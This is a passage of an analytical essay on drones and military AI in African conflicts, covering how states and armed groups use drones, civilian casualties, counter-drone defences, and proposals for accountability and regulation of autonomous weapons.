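The RSF meanwhile obtained its own drones through foreign sponsors. In July 2024, a drone attack on a graduation parade in eastern Sudan nearly killed the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. Allen sees the same pattern as in Libya, where outside powers made up for any advantage their side lost.

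Somalia has the longest record of strikes. American and, more recently, Turkish drones have helped the government retake territory, and an American drone killed Al-Shabaab's leader, Ahmed Abdi Godane, in 2014. The militants spread out, moved to places that are harder to watch from the air and returned to hit-and-run attacks, while the government lacked the troops to hold the territory it had retaken. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies now describes Al-Shabaab as on "the precipice of taking Mogadishu", and blames a power-sharing dispute between Somalia's federal and state governments. This explanation fits Allen and Okpali's argument about the political causes of conflict.

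### When do drones give an advantage?

Kurtz and colleagues propose that MALE drones are likely to give one side a clear strategic advantage when its enemy has neither such drones nor the means to shoot them down, fights in the open rather than as guerrillas, and is on terrain with little cover. They find that these three conditions rarely occur together in Africa.

The Tigrayan advance of 2021 came close to meeting all three. The rebels had no drones and little air defence, and they were moving as a conventional army across fairly flat country. Drones would have been much less useful if the rebels had withdrawn to their mountains and fought as guerrillas, which Kurtz and colleagues say is why the government halted its counter-offensive at Tigray's border. In Libya and Sudan, by contrast, both sides had foreign suppliers, and in Somalia, Al-Shabaab could go back to guerrilla warfare.

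Chad fits the conditions best. Its rebels have no state sponsor, and to threaten the capital they must drive across hundreds of kilometres of desert. French warplanes used to stop rebel columns. Chad bought Turkish drones in 2023 and decided the next year to end the French military presence. Kurtz and colleagues think its own ability to make precision strikes was necessary for that decision. If the drones deter rebels from setting out, their main effect will never appear in ACLED's figures. But when Kurtz and colleagues wrote, the rebels had not yet tested the drones by advancing on the capital, and some observers doubted that drones carrying so few missiles could replace French jets.

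In a study with Ash Rossiter, Cannon similarly found that drones were unlikely to change the course of conflicts much in most of sub-Saharan Africa, largely because of distance, weather, terrain and a lack of trained crews and bases. In 2022 Ethiopia had to move its TB2s about 300 kilometres, from near Addis Ababa to Bahir Dar, to reach targets in Tigray. Dust storms impair cameras, and clouds may force a drone to fly low enough for soldiers to shoot at it with small arms. Burkina Faso lost one of its five TB2s in a crash in 2023.

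Cannon disagrees with Allen and with Kurtz and colleagues about where drones are most useful. He thinks they are most useful in irregular wars, for hitting supply convoys and particular people, and far less decisive against massed troops. The disagreement is partly about what counts as useful. One missile is enough to kill a guerrilla leader, if the drone can find him. An army on the march is easier to find, but a small fleet of TB2s can't destroy it alone because each carries only four missiles. Ethiopia in 2021 suggests that drones can do more against massed troops than Cannon allows, at least when the troops have outrun their supplies. Mali shows the limits of hunting individuals, since its government had reported only one successful strike on a high-value target after two years of flying TB2s.

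Kurtz and colleagues had these four wars in mind when they wrote, so the wars are not an independent test of the three conditions. Later events in Mali are a better test, but they depended on small drones, which Kurtz and colleagues had deliberately left out of their analysis.

### Armed groups acquire drones

In 2021, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Drones and Violent Nonstate Actors in Africa* noted that nobody had yet carried out a drone strike on a hotel, airport or similar major target in Africa. Insurgents, militias and other armed groups outside a recognised government's military mainly used drones to watch their enemies. The next year, Allen and Okpali predicted that such groups would adopt the new technology.

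By April 2025 Allen counted nine countries where armed groups had acquired and used drones: Burkina Faso, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya, Libya, Mali, Mozambique, Nigeria, Somalia and Sudan. These groups differ widely. The RSF has large Chinese drones and foreign backers, while jihadists in the Sahel were dropping homemade bombs from small commercial drones. Allen doesn't say in how many of the nine countries the groups had used drones to attack. *African Non-State Actors Put Drones on the Attack* (Dass, 2025) traces their shift from using drones to gather intelligence to using them for strikes.

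Lyammouri and Milnes (2026), in *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, give the most detailed account of that shift. They analysed 245 drone incidents involving armed groups in seven West and Central African countries from September 2023 to early July 2026. Four of those countries (Niger, Togo, Cameroon and Benin) were not on Allen's list.

The series begins with the bombing of a militia camp in central Mali by JNIM, a jihadist coalition linked to al-Qaeda. JNIM still carries out the most strikes, but by mid-2026 it had shown no new capability for over a year. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group in northern Mali, started ten months later and learned faster. By June 2025 it was attacking vehicles with anti-tank warheads on small first-person view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Lyammouri and Milnes attribute the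 FLA's precision to skilled operators, so the progress is in flying and bomb-making and isn't evidence of AI.

In 2026 armed groups chose more ambitious targets. On 28 January, Islamic State fighters on motorcycles attacked Niger's main military airfield, in the capital, with mortars and drones. Accounts differ on whether the drones struck anything or only guided the attack. In February the M23 rebels hit Kisangani airport in the Democratic Republic of Congo with a drone, according to NANHRI, a network of African human rights institutions. On 11 March the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against a military camp at Gao airport in Mali. Lyammouri and Milnes call this a swarm, but acknowledge that it wasn't one by NATO's strict definition.

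In April the FLA and JNIM together seized parts of Kidal, a northern town that the Malian army had earlier captured with the help of drones. During the assault they used FPV drones to hit the ground station that controlled the army's TB2s. A year earlier, Kurtz and colleagues had described a "stark asymmetry" in drones between Mali's army and the rebels. The rebels reduced it without acquiring any MALE drones, by attacking the ground equipment these aircraft depend on. The assault also relied on fighters attacking from several directions, so it supports Allen's point that somebody must occupy the ground.

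The attacks continued in September, when JNIM's exploding drones hit a drone base at Sévaré in central Mali, according to allAfrica's *Mali* (2026). Noude (2026) reports in *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* that on 28 September JNIM opened an ambush near Niono with drone strikes and killed at least four Russians. In early December Tuareg rebels claimed further drone attacks on an army base, according to Europa Press' *Un grupo rebelde tuareg reivindica nuevos ataques con drones contra el Ejército* (2026).

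Outside knowledge has probably helped. The title of Daily Sabah's *African insurgents take to skies with Ukraine-inspired drone tactics* (2026) links the insurgents' tactics to Ukraine. In a 2026 allAfrica analysis, Karen Allen (not Nate Allen) writes that both armies and armed groups in Africa seem to be acquiring Ukrainian expertise. She puts the price of a Chinese Mavic, a commercial drone that Ukraine uses in combat, at under $5,000. That is about a thousandth of the price of a TB2.

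### Allen's revised view and the defences he recommends

Allen's view of who benefits from AI and drones has changed substantially. In 2022 he and Okpali expected AI to extend the reach of state armies, with insurgents adapting in response. In 2025 he wrote that armed groups were increasingly challenging governments' technological advantage. In October 2026 he concluded in *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) that easier access to drones had "given nonstate actors an advantage", at least in small drones, and that African governments would need layered defences.

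Allen's position on whether technology decides wars has changed less. In 2025 he had called the spread of drones a "revolution", a word he and Okpali had avoided for AI, but in the same study he insisted that drones can't occupy or govern territory. That applies to insurgents too. The Africa Center calls their advantage "asymmetric", a more limited claim than saying they are stronger. Mali's army still has far more powerful aircraft than its enemies, but a group with a few cheap drones can choose where to attack, while the army must protect every base.

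Lyammouri and Milnes found that defenders used counter-drone systems in only ten of the 245 incidents. The true share may be higher, because an attack that defenders stop is less likely to be reported than one that kills people. Sudan's army shot down most of the RSF's drones, which suggests that defences work where an army has them.

Defences need layers because each kind has gaps. In his 2025 study, Allen listed radar and acoustic sensors to detect drones, jamming to break their radio or GPS signals, and nets or interceptors to bring them down. Jamming fails against drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which the FLA has reportedly had since July 2025, and interceptors run out. At Gao, a Russian air-defence system stopped most of the first wave but failed against the second.

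Lyammouri and Milnes used an AI-assisted simulation, based on the Sahel incidents and Ukrainian training data, to compare defences against drones. In their model, an integrated system stopped about 90 per cent of ordinary drones but only 51 per cent of fibre-optic ones. Equipment that soldiers carry stopped 29 per cent of the drones in combined air and ground assaults but hardly reduced casualties, because the fighters on the ground still got through. These results come from a model, not from battle, and depend heavily on how often the enemy attacks, which most bases seem to estimate badly. Smoke grenades, with training in how to use them, were one of the cheapest measures and cut expected casualties by 17 to 25 per cent, even at bases with no other defence against drones.

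## Who is harmed, and what rules does Allen propose?

Drones and other aircraft killed 1,418 civilians in 2023, up from 149 in 2020, according to ADF, which cites Bloomberg. The figures presumably cover Africa, since they appear in a passage about African governments buying drones, but ADF doesn't say so. They also combine drone strikes with attacks by crewed aircraft, so they don't show how many civilians died because governments had bought drones.

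Crewed aircraft probably account for many of the deaths. Allen's totals for drone strikes since 2011 leave only about 1,900 deaths, including fighters, for all years except 2024, so drones can hardly have killed all 1,418 civilians in 2023. According to the Institute for Security Studies, Drone Wars UK, a research group that counts only drone strikes, found that they killed nearly 1,000 African civilians in 50 incidents between November 2021 and November 2024. The group calls this "an absolute minimum". The average of about twenty deaths per incident suggests that the count mostly captures large strikes and misses many that killed one or two people.

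ADF reported in April 2025 that Beacon Consulting, a Nigerian security firm, had documented 18 mistaken drone strikes by Nigerian forces that killed more than 400 civilians over "six or seven years".

In the most recent figures, the UN Human Rights Office confirmed that the war in Sudan killed at least 2,230 civilians from January to October 2026, more than 1,630 of them in drone strikes, according to allAfrica's *2,230 Civilian Deaths in Sudan in 10 Months, Most From Drone Strikes* (2026). If the counts are comparable, drones killed more civilians in Sudan in those ten months than drones and crewed aircraft together killed across Africa in 2023.

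Drones caused more than 80 per cent of the 1,390 civilian deaths in the first half of the year, according to allAfrica's *UN Report Details Deadly Civilian Impact of Surge in Drone Strikes* (2026). Subtracting those deaths from the ten-month total suggests the share fell to roughly 60 per cent from July to October. But drone strikes escalated sharply in October. The UN documented at least 306 deaths in the first three weeks of that month, from strikes it attributed to both the army and the RSF, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Drone Strikes Killed 306 in Three Weeks* (2026). The strikes hit homes, markets, hospitals, power stations and places where displaced people were sheltering.

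These figures cover drones in general, and none shows that AI chose a target. ACCORD, a South African conflict-resolution organisation, calls Sudan a "live laboratory for autonomous drone warfare", but the UN's casualty figures don't support that description, because piloted drones can kill just as many people.

### Is the technology to blame?

ADF reports that Allen told Bloomberg "it's not about the technology, it's about how they're used". He added that there was a pattern of using drones in ways that greatly harmed civilians.

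Strikes in three countries in early 2024 show what he may have had in mind. On 19 February an Ethiopian drone hit a truck near Sasit, in the Amhara region, killing at least 30 civilians. Witnesses said the passengers were returning from a baptism. In March two strikes on the village of Amasrakad in Mali killed 13 women and children, according to Amnesty International. The Malian army said the strikes had helped neutralise "many terrorists". Two days later a drone killed nearly two dozen people outside Mogadishu. Unnamed security sources said a Turkish drone was involved, but it was unclear who was responsible.

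The laws of war already cover such strikes, although they contain no special rules for drones. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take precautions such as verifying a target, and refrain from attacking if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Whether a mistaken strike is a crime under these rules depends on what the attackers knew and what they did to check.

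Better cameras, longer observation and better training might have prevented some of the strikes that Beacon counted as inadvertent, but better cameras don't protect civilians from a commander who intends to hit them. In Sudan, the UN found that the deliberate targeting of civilians and indiscriminate attacks had persisted throughout the war.

This supports Allen's point that conduct matters, but he separates the technology from its use too sharply. Drones let an army attack without risking a pilot, and some critics fear that this makes governments more willing to use force. In his 2023 account of why drones spread, Allen emphasised that they had become cheaper and easier to use. A government that can afford to strike every week will have more chances to make mistakes, even if its crews are no more careless than before.

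### What AI could add

AI could make identification worse in places unlike those where it was trained. A recognition system trained on pictures of military convoys elsewhere might label a crowded truck in Amhara as a troop carrier. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Webinar Series* (2025), a set of six online seminars on AI and African security, listed poor data, a tendency to fail in new circumstances and reasoning that people cannot understand among the dangers of military AI. If an army's records of past suspects come mostly from one ethnic group or district, software trained on them may also be biased and treat other people from that group or district as suspicious.

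Supporters of autonomous weapons, by contrast, argue that AI could make strikes more precise and that machines don't get tired or take revenge, according to the Institute for Security Studies. Machines also don't loot or commit sexual violence, which are serious problems in many African wars. The argument is strongest where soldiers kill out of panic or anger. It doesn't hold when commanders order attacks on civilians, because a machine could carry out the order without the reluctance a soldier might feel.

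Keeping a person involved may help, depending on what that person does. In a "human-in-the-loop" system, an operator must approve each attack. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, the software selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can intervene. This gives the person less control, especially when there are only a few seconds to act. Even in a human-in-the-loop system, approval means little if the operator accepts the computer's advice without questioning it. Carlos Batallas of IE School of Politics, Economics and Global Affairs in Spain warns against this, ADF reports.

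AI would also make it harder to decide who is responsible. If software wrongly labels a truck as a military vehicle and an operator approves the strike, the operator can blame the software, the commander can say the crew followed procedure, and the army can blame the manufacturer. The manufacturer can reply that its software only gives advice and that the army used it in the wrong setting.

SIPRI, a Stockholm peace research institute whose work ADF cites, says the laws of war are commonly interpreted as requiring users of autonomous weapons to be able to predict and limit the weapons' effects. On that reading, a commander who deploys such a weapon without knowing how it will behave is already at fault. Convicting that commander of a war crime would be harder, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge.

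But the Mogadishu strike shows that responsibility can be unclear even when no AI is involved. If no government admits to a strike, a court can't ask what the operator saw. The most useful first step would be for armies to acknowledge their strikes and keep the video and any output from targeting software for independent investigators to examine.

### Allen's proposals of 2023

The 2022 article proposed no detailed rules. Allen went further the next year in *Turning off autopilot*, a brief for the Security Institute for Governance and Leadership in Africa at Stellenbosch University in South Africa. He proposed that African governments protect sensitive sites, bring drone surveillance under data protection law, write standards for ethical use, and take part in UN debates on norms for AI.

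The first proposal responds to Allen's concern that the spread of drones may sometimes benefit criminals and terrorists more than states. ADF reports him noting that an Iranian-designed Shahed attack drone costs $20,000 to build, while bringing it down may cost up to $500,000. Some smaller drones that can destroy a tank cost $450. Allen wanted governments to monitor and limit drone flights around strategic sites, including by geofencing, which means loading a map of forbidden areas into a drone's software. The software then blocks take-off in those areas or stops the drone at the boundary.

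Geofencing would require governments to decide which sites to protect, and manufacturers to install the maps and keep them up to date. A government could enforce this by checking imported drones and punishing sellers who ignore the rule. Geofencing would work against careless hobbyists and some unskilled attackers, but not against a group that builds its own drones or replaces the software, as the separatists who attacked Gao airport could presumably do. Sites like the airport also need physical defences. African air force chiefs agreed at a meeting in Senegal that the continent urgently needed air defences against drones, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons*.

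The proposal also protects bases and airports better than it protects villages. An army could programme its own drones not to fire near hospitals, schools and camps for displaced people. But the army would control the software and could switch the restriction off, so somebody outside the chain of command would need to check it.

Allen's second proposal is to protect privacy by bringing drone surveillance under data protection law. Drones can film people who aren't suspected of anything, and an army may keep the footage for years or combine it with a face-recognition database. The law would have to limit what the security forces collect, how long they keep it and whom they share it with. This could be the easiest of the four proposals to enforce, because a data protection authority can investigate and impose penalties. However, such laws often exempt national security, which would exclude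 the flights that matter most here. A regulator would need legal authority over the army and enough independence to use it.

The third proposal, ethical guidelines on when and how to use drones, comes closest to addressing civilian deaths. Useful guidelines would state who may approve a strike, how long a crew must observe a target first, and what must happen after a report of civilian casualties. But guidelines are not binding on their own. A government would have to write them into military orders, train crews to follow them, and discipline those who don't.

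Nigeria has taken a step in this direction. ADF reports that Kabir Adamu, Beacon's managing director, said the military had created several units to ensure it complied with the law. He also said the military was under "enormous pressure" to prevent more mistaken strikes. That pressure may matter more than the units, because an army can easily ignore the findings of its own investigations.

The strongest objection to both of these national proposals comes from Tombe and Kilungu (2026), in *Priorities for Africa*, a brief for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank. They argue that global rules are not enough and that national commitments need strong state institutions, and they discuss weak institutions in Kenya and Ethiopia. Ethiopia is an especially hard case for Allen's approach because a government that bombs its own regions has little reason to create a regulator that could stop it.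 His proposals could help a government that wants to reduce civilian harm but lacks the procedures, though they offer little protection from one that doesn't want to.

### The toolkit of 2026

Allen then led work on a more practical guide, the 76-page toolkit *Artificial Intelligence for Africa's Defense Forces*. He told ADF that the project began in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and a webinar that attracted strong interest from the Africa Center's former students, most of whom work in security. In April 2025, the Center brought 15 representatives of 13 African countries to Washington for a workshop, and their discussions shaped the framework. The Center released the toolkit on 27 February 2026.

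According to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies, the framework has five parts: reasons for adopting AI, areas where armed forces can apply it, management, adaptation to African conditions, and strategy. Allen wanted the toolkit to be useful to presidents, defence chiefs and mid-level officers. He said plenty of guidance on military AI existed worldwide, but none of it focused exclusively on Africa.

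About twenty case studies show what African forces already do. Mauritania, for example, has a national AI strategy with a specific focus on defence, which few countries have. Zambia uses AI to search data from border posts, tollbooths and other sources for signs of human trafficking. Both cases fit the toolkit's broad purpose, but neither involves a weapon, and a system that flags suspicious journeys for an official to check raises different problems from one that selects people as missile targets.

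The section on management describes how an armed force defines what it wants a system to do, develops the software, deploys it, maintains it and withdraws it when it no longer meets its objectives. This process could restrain use if the objectives include limits on harm. An air force might withdraw a recognition system that mistakes civilian trucks for military ones more often than human crews do. But if its only objective is to find more targets, a system that finds many fighters and some civilians would still pass review.

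A guide to adoption can therefore restrain an army as a good procurement process does, by making officers ask questions before they buy. Allen made a similar point at an Africa Center webinar, saying that adopting a system isn't enough and that armed forces must think about the context in which they will use it. The toolkit also includes risk-management tools and resources on the ethical use of AI. But an army can adopt the parts that help it fight and ignore the rest, because nobody outside has the power to check.

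How the toolkit deals with unlawful strikes is also unclear. Neither the Center's description nor ADF's account mentions who would be held responsible for one, but both are summaries, so the omission is weak evidence about the toolkit itself. Before the toolkit, one of the Center's 2025 webinars covered possible violations of the laws of war, using Nigeria's drones as its example.

Other guidance has similar limits. UNIDIR's *Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy* (2024), from the UN's disarmament research institute, tells governments to assess international law, ethics and the risks of AI when they draft a strategy, and its chapter on implementation has a section on accountability. But Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the institute, told an Africa Center webinar that the draft guidelines were meant as a "toolbox" and did not aim to be "proscriptive", according to ADF Magazine.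 SIPRI (2025) goes further on responsibility, recommending that practices throughout a system's life should ensure human accountability. Even so, no one could be punished under that recommendation unless a law or military order backed it.

### Africa, its suppliers and the United Nations

Allen's fourth proposal, to take part in UN debates, could lead to binding rules. It would require governments to send diplomats who understand the technology and to agree on what they want. SIPRI noted that there were no legally binding international rules specific to military AI as of July 2025.

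African governments have already shown that they want some regulation. On 2 December 2024, 166 countries, including every African state, voted in the UN General Assembly for a new forum on regulating autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Security Studies. China, India, Iran and Turkey, which all sell arms to African countries, abstained. The Institute concludes that the continent's suppliers are "not keen on restricting killer robots", though abstaining doesn't prove that these four governments would reject every binding limit. A Russian diplomat was blunter in 2023, saying that many delegations gave priority to human control but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". The Institute adds that the United States under Donald Trump has been dismantling its own limits on developing autonomous weapons.

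Suppliers that stay outside a treaty can weaken it by continuing to sell the weapons it forbids. African governments could still restrict what they buy and how their forces use it. They could write these limits into purchase contracts, for example by requiring that a drone be unable to attack without an operator's approval. This would be easier if several buyers made the same demand, because a single small customer has little influence over Turkey or China.

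A common African position has been slow to emerge. The African Union published a continental AI strategy in 2024, but the Africa Center for Strategic Studies pointed out that it doesn't explicitly address military use. ACCORD describes the Union's peace and security institutions as "dangerously under-equipped" to govern AI in war. Oyewole and colleagues object that the debate on autonomous weapons includes too few African perspectives. They want governments to weigh better intelligence and fewer military casualties against the risks to human rights, democracy and sovereignty. That is sensible, because a country fighting an insurgency with too few soldiers may judge these weapons differently from a rich country with no insurgency. But a government weighing the benefits and risks could easily undercount harm to people who oppose it.

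Some African states have begun to take part more actively. Kenya hosted a workshop on responsible military AI in 2024, where its defence secretary, Aden Duale, promised "ethical AI practices in military operations", ADF Magazine reports. Morocco sent the UN a paper in 2025 on the opportunities and challenges of military AI, though it explicitly excluded lethal autonomous weapons. Ndege (2026) argues in *The global debate over AI warfare is coming to Nairobi* that Africa is likely to be among the first places to test the consequences of military AI. That gives African negotiators a strong claim to be heard, but they will need evidence from their own wars. The Institute for Security Studies warns that a lack of documented evidence leaves the continent "ill-equipped to shape" the policy debate on drones.

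The Africa Center for Strategic Studies noted in 2025 that governments had spent a little over a decade in formal talks on whether to regulate autonomous weapons, held under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members decide by consensus, so one government can hold up a binding text. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, and it is still unclear whether any agreement will have legal force.

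Even a binding text wouldn't cover a drone whose pilot chooses to fire on a market if it applied only to autonomous weapons. The laws of war already forbid deliberate attacks on civilians, but both sides in Sudan have kept hitting markets and hospitals. New rules could still stop armies from handing such decisions to software, which would be worth achieving before autonomous weapons become common in Africa.
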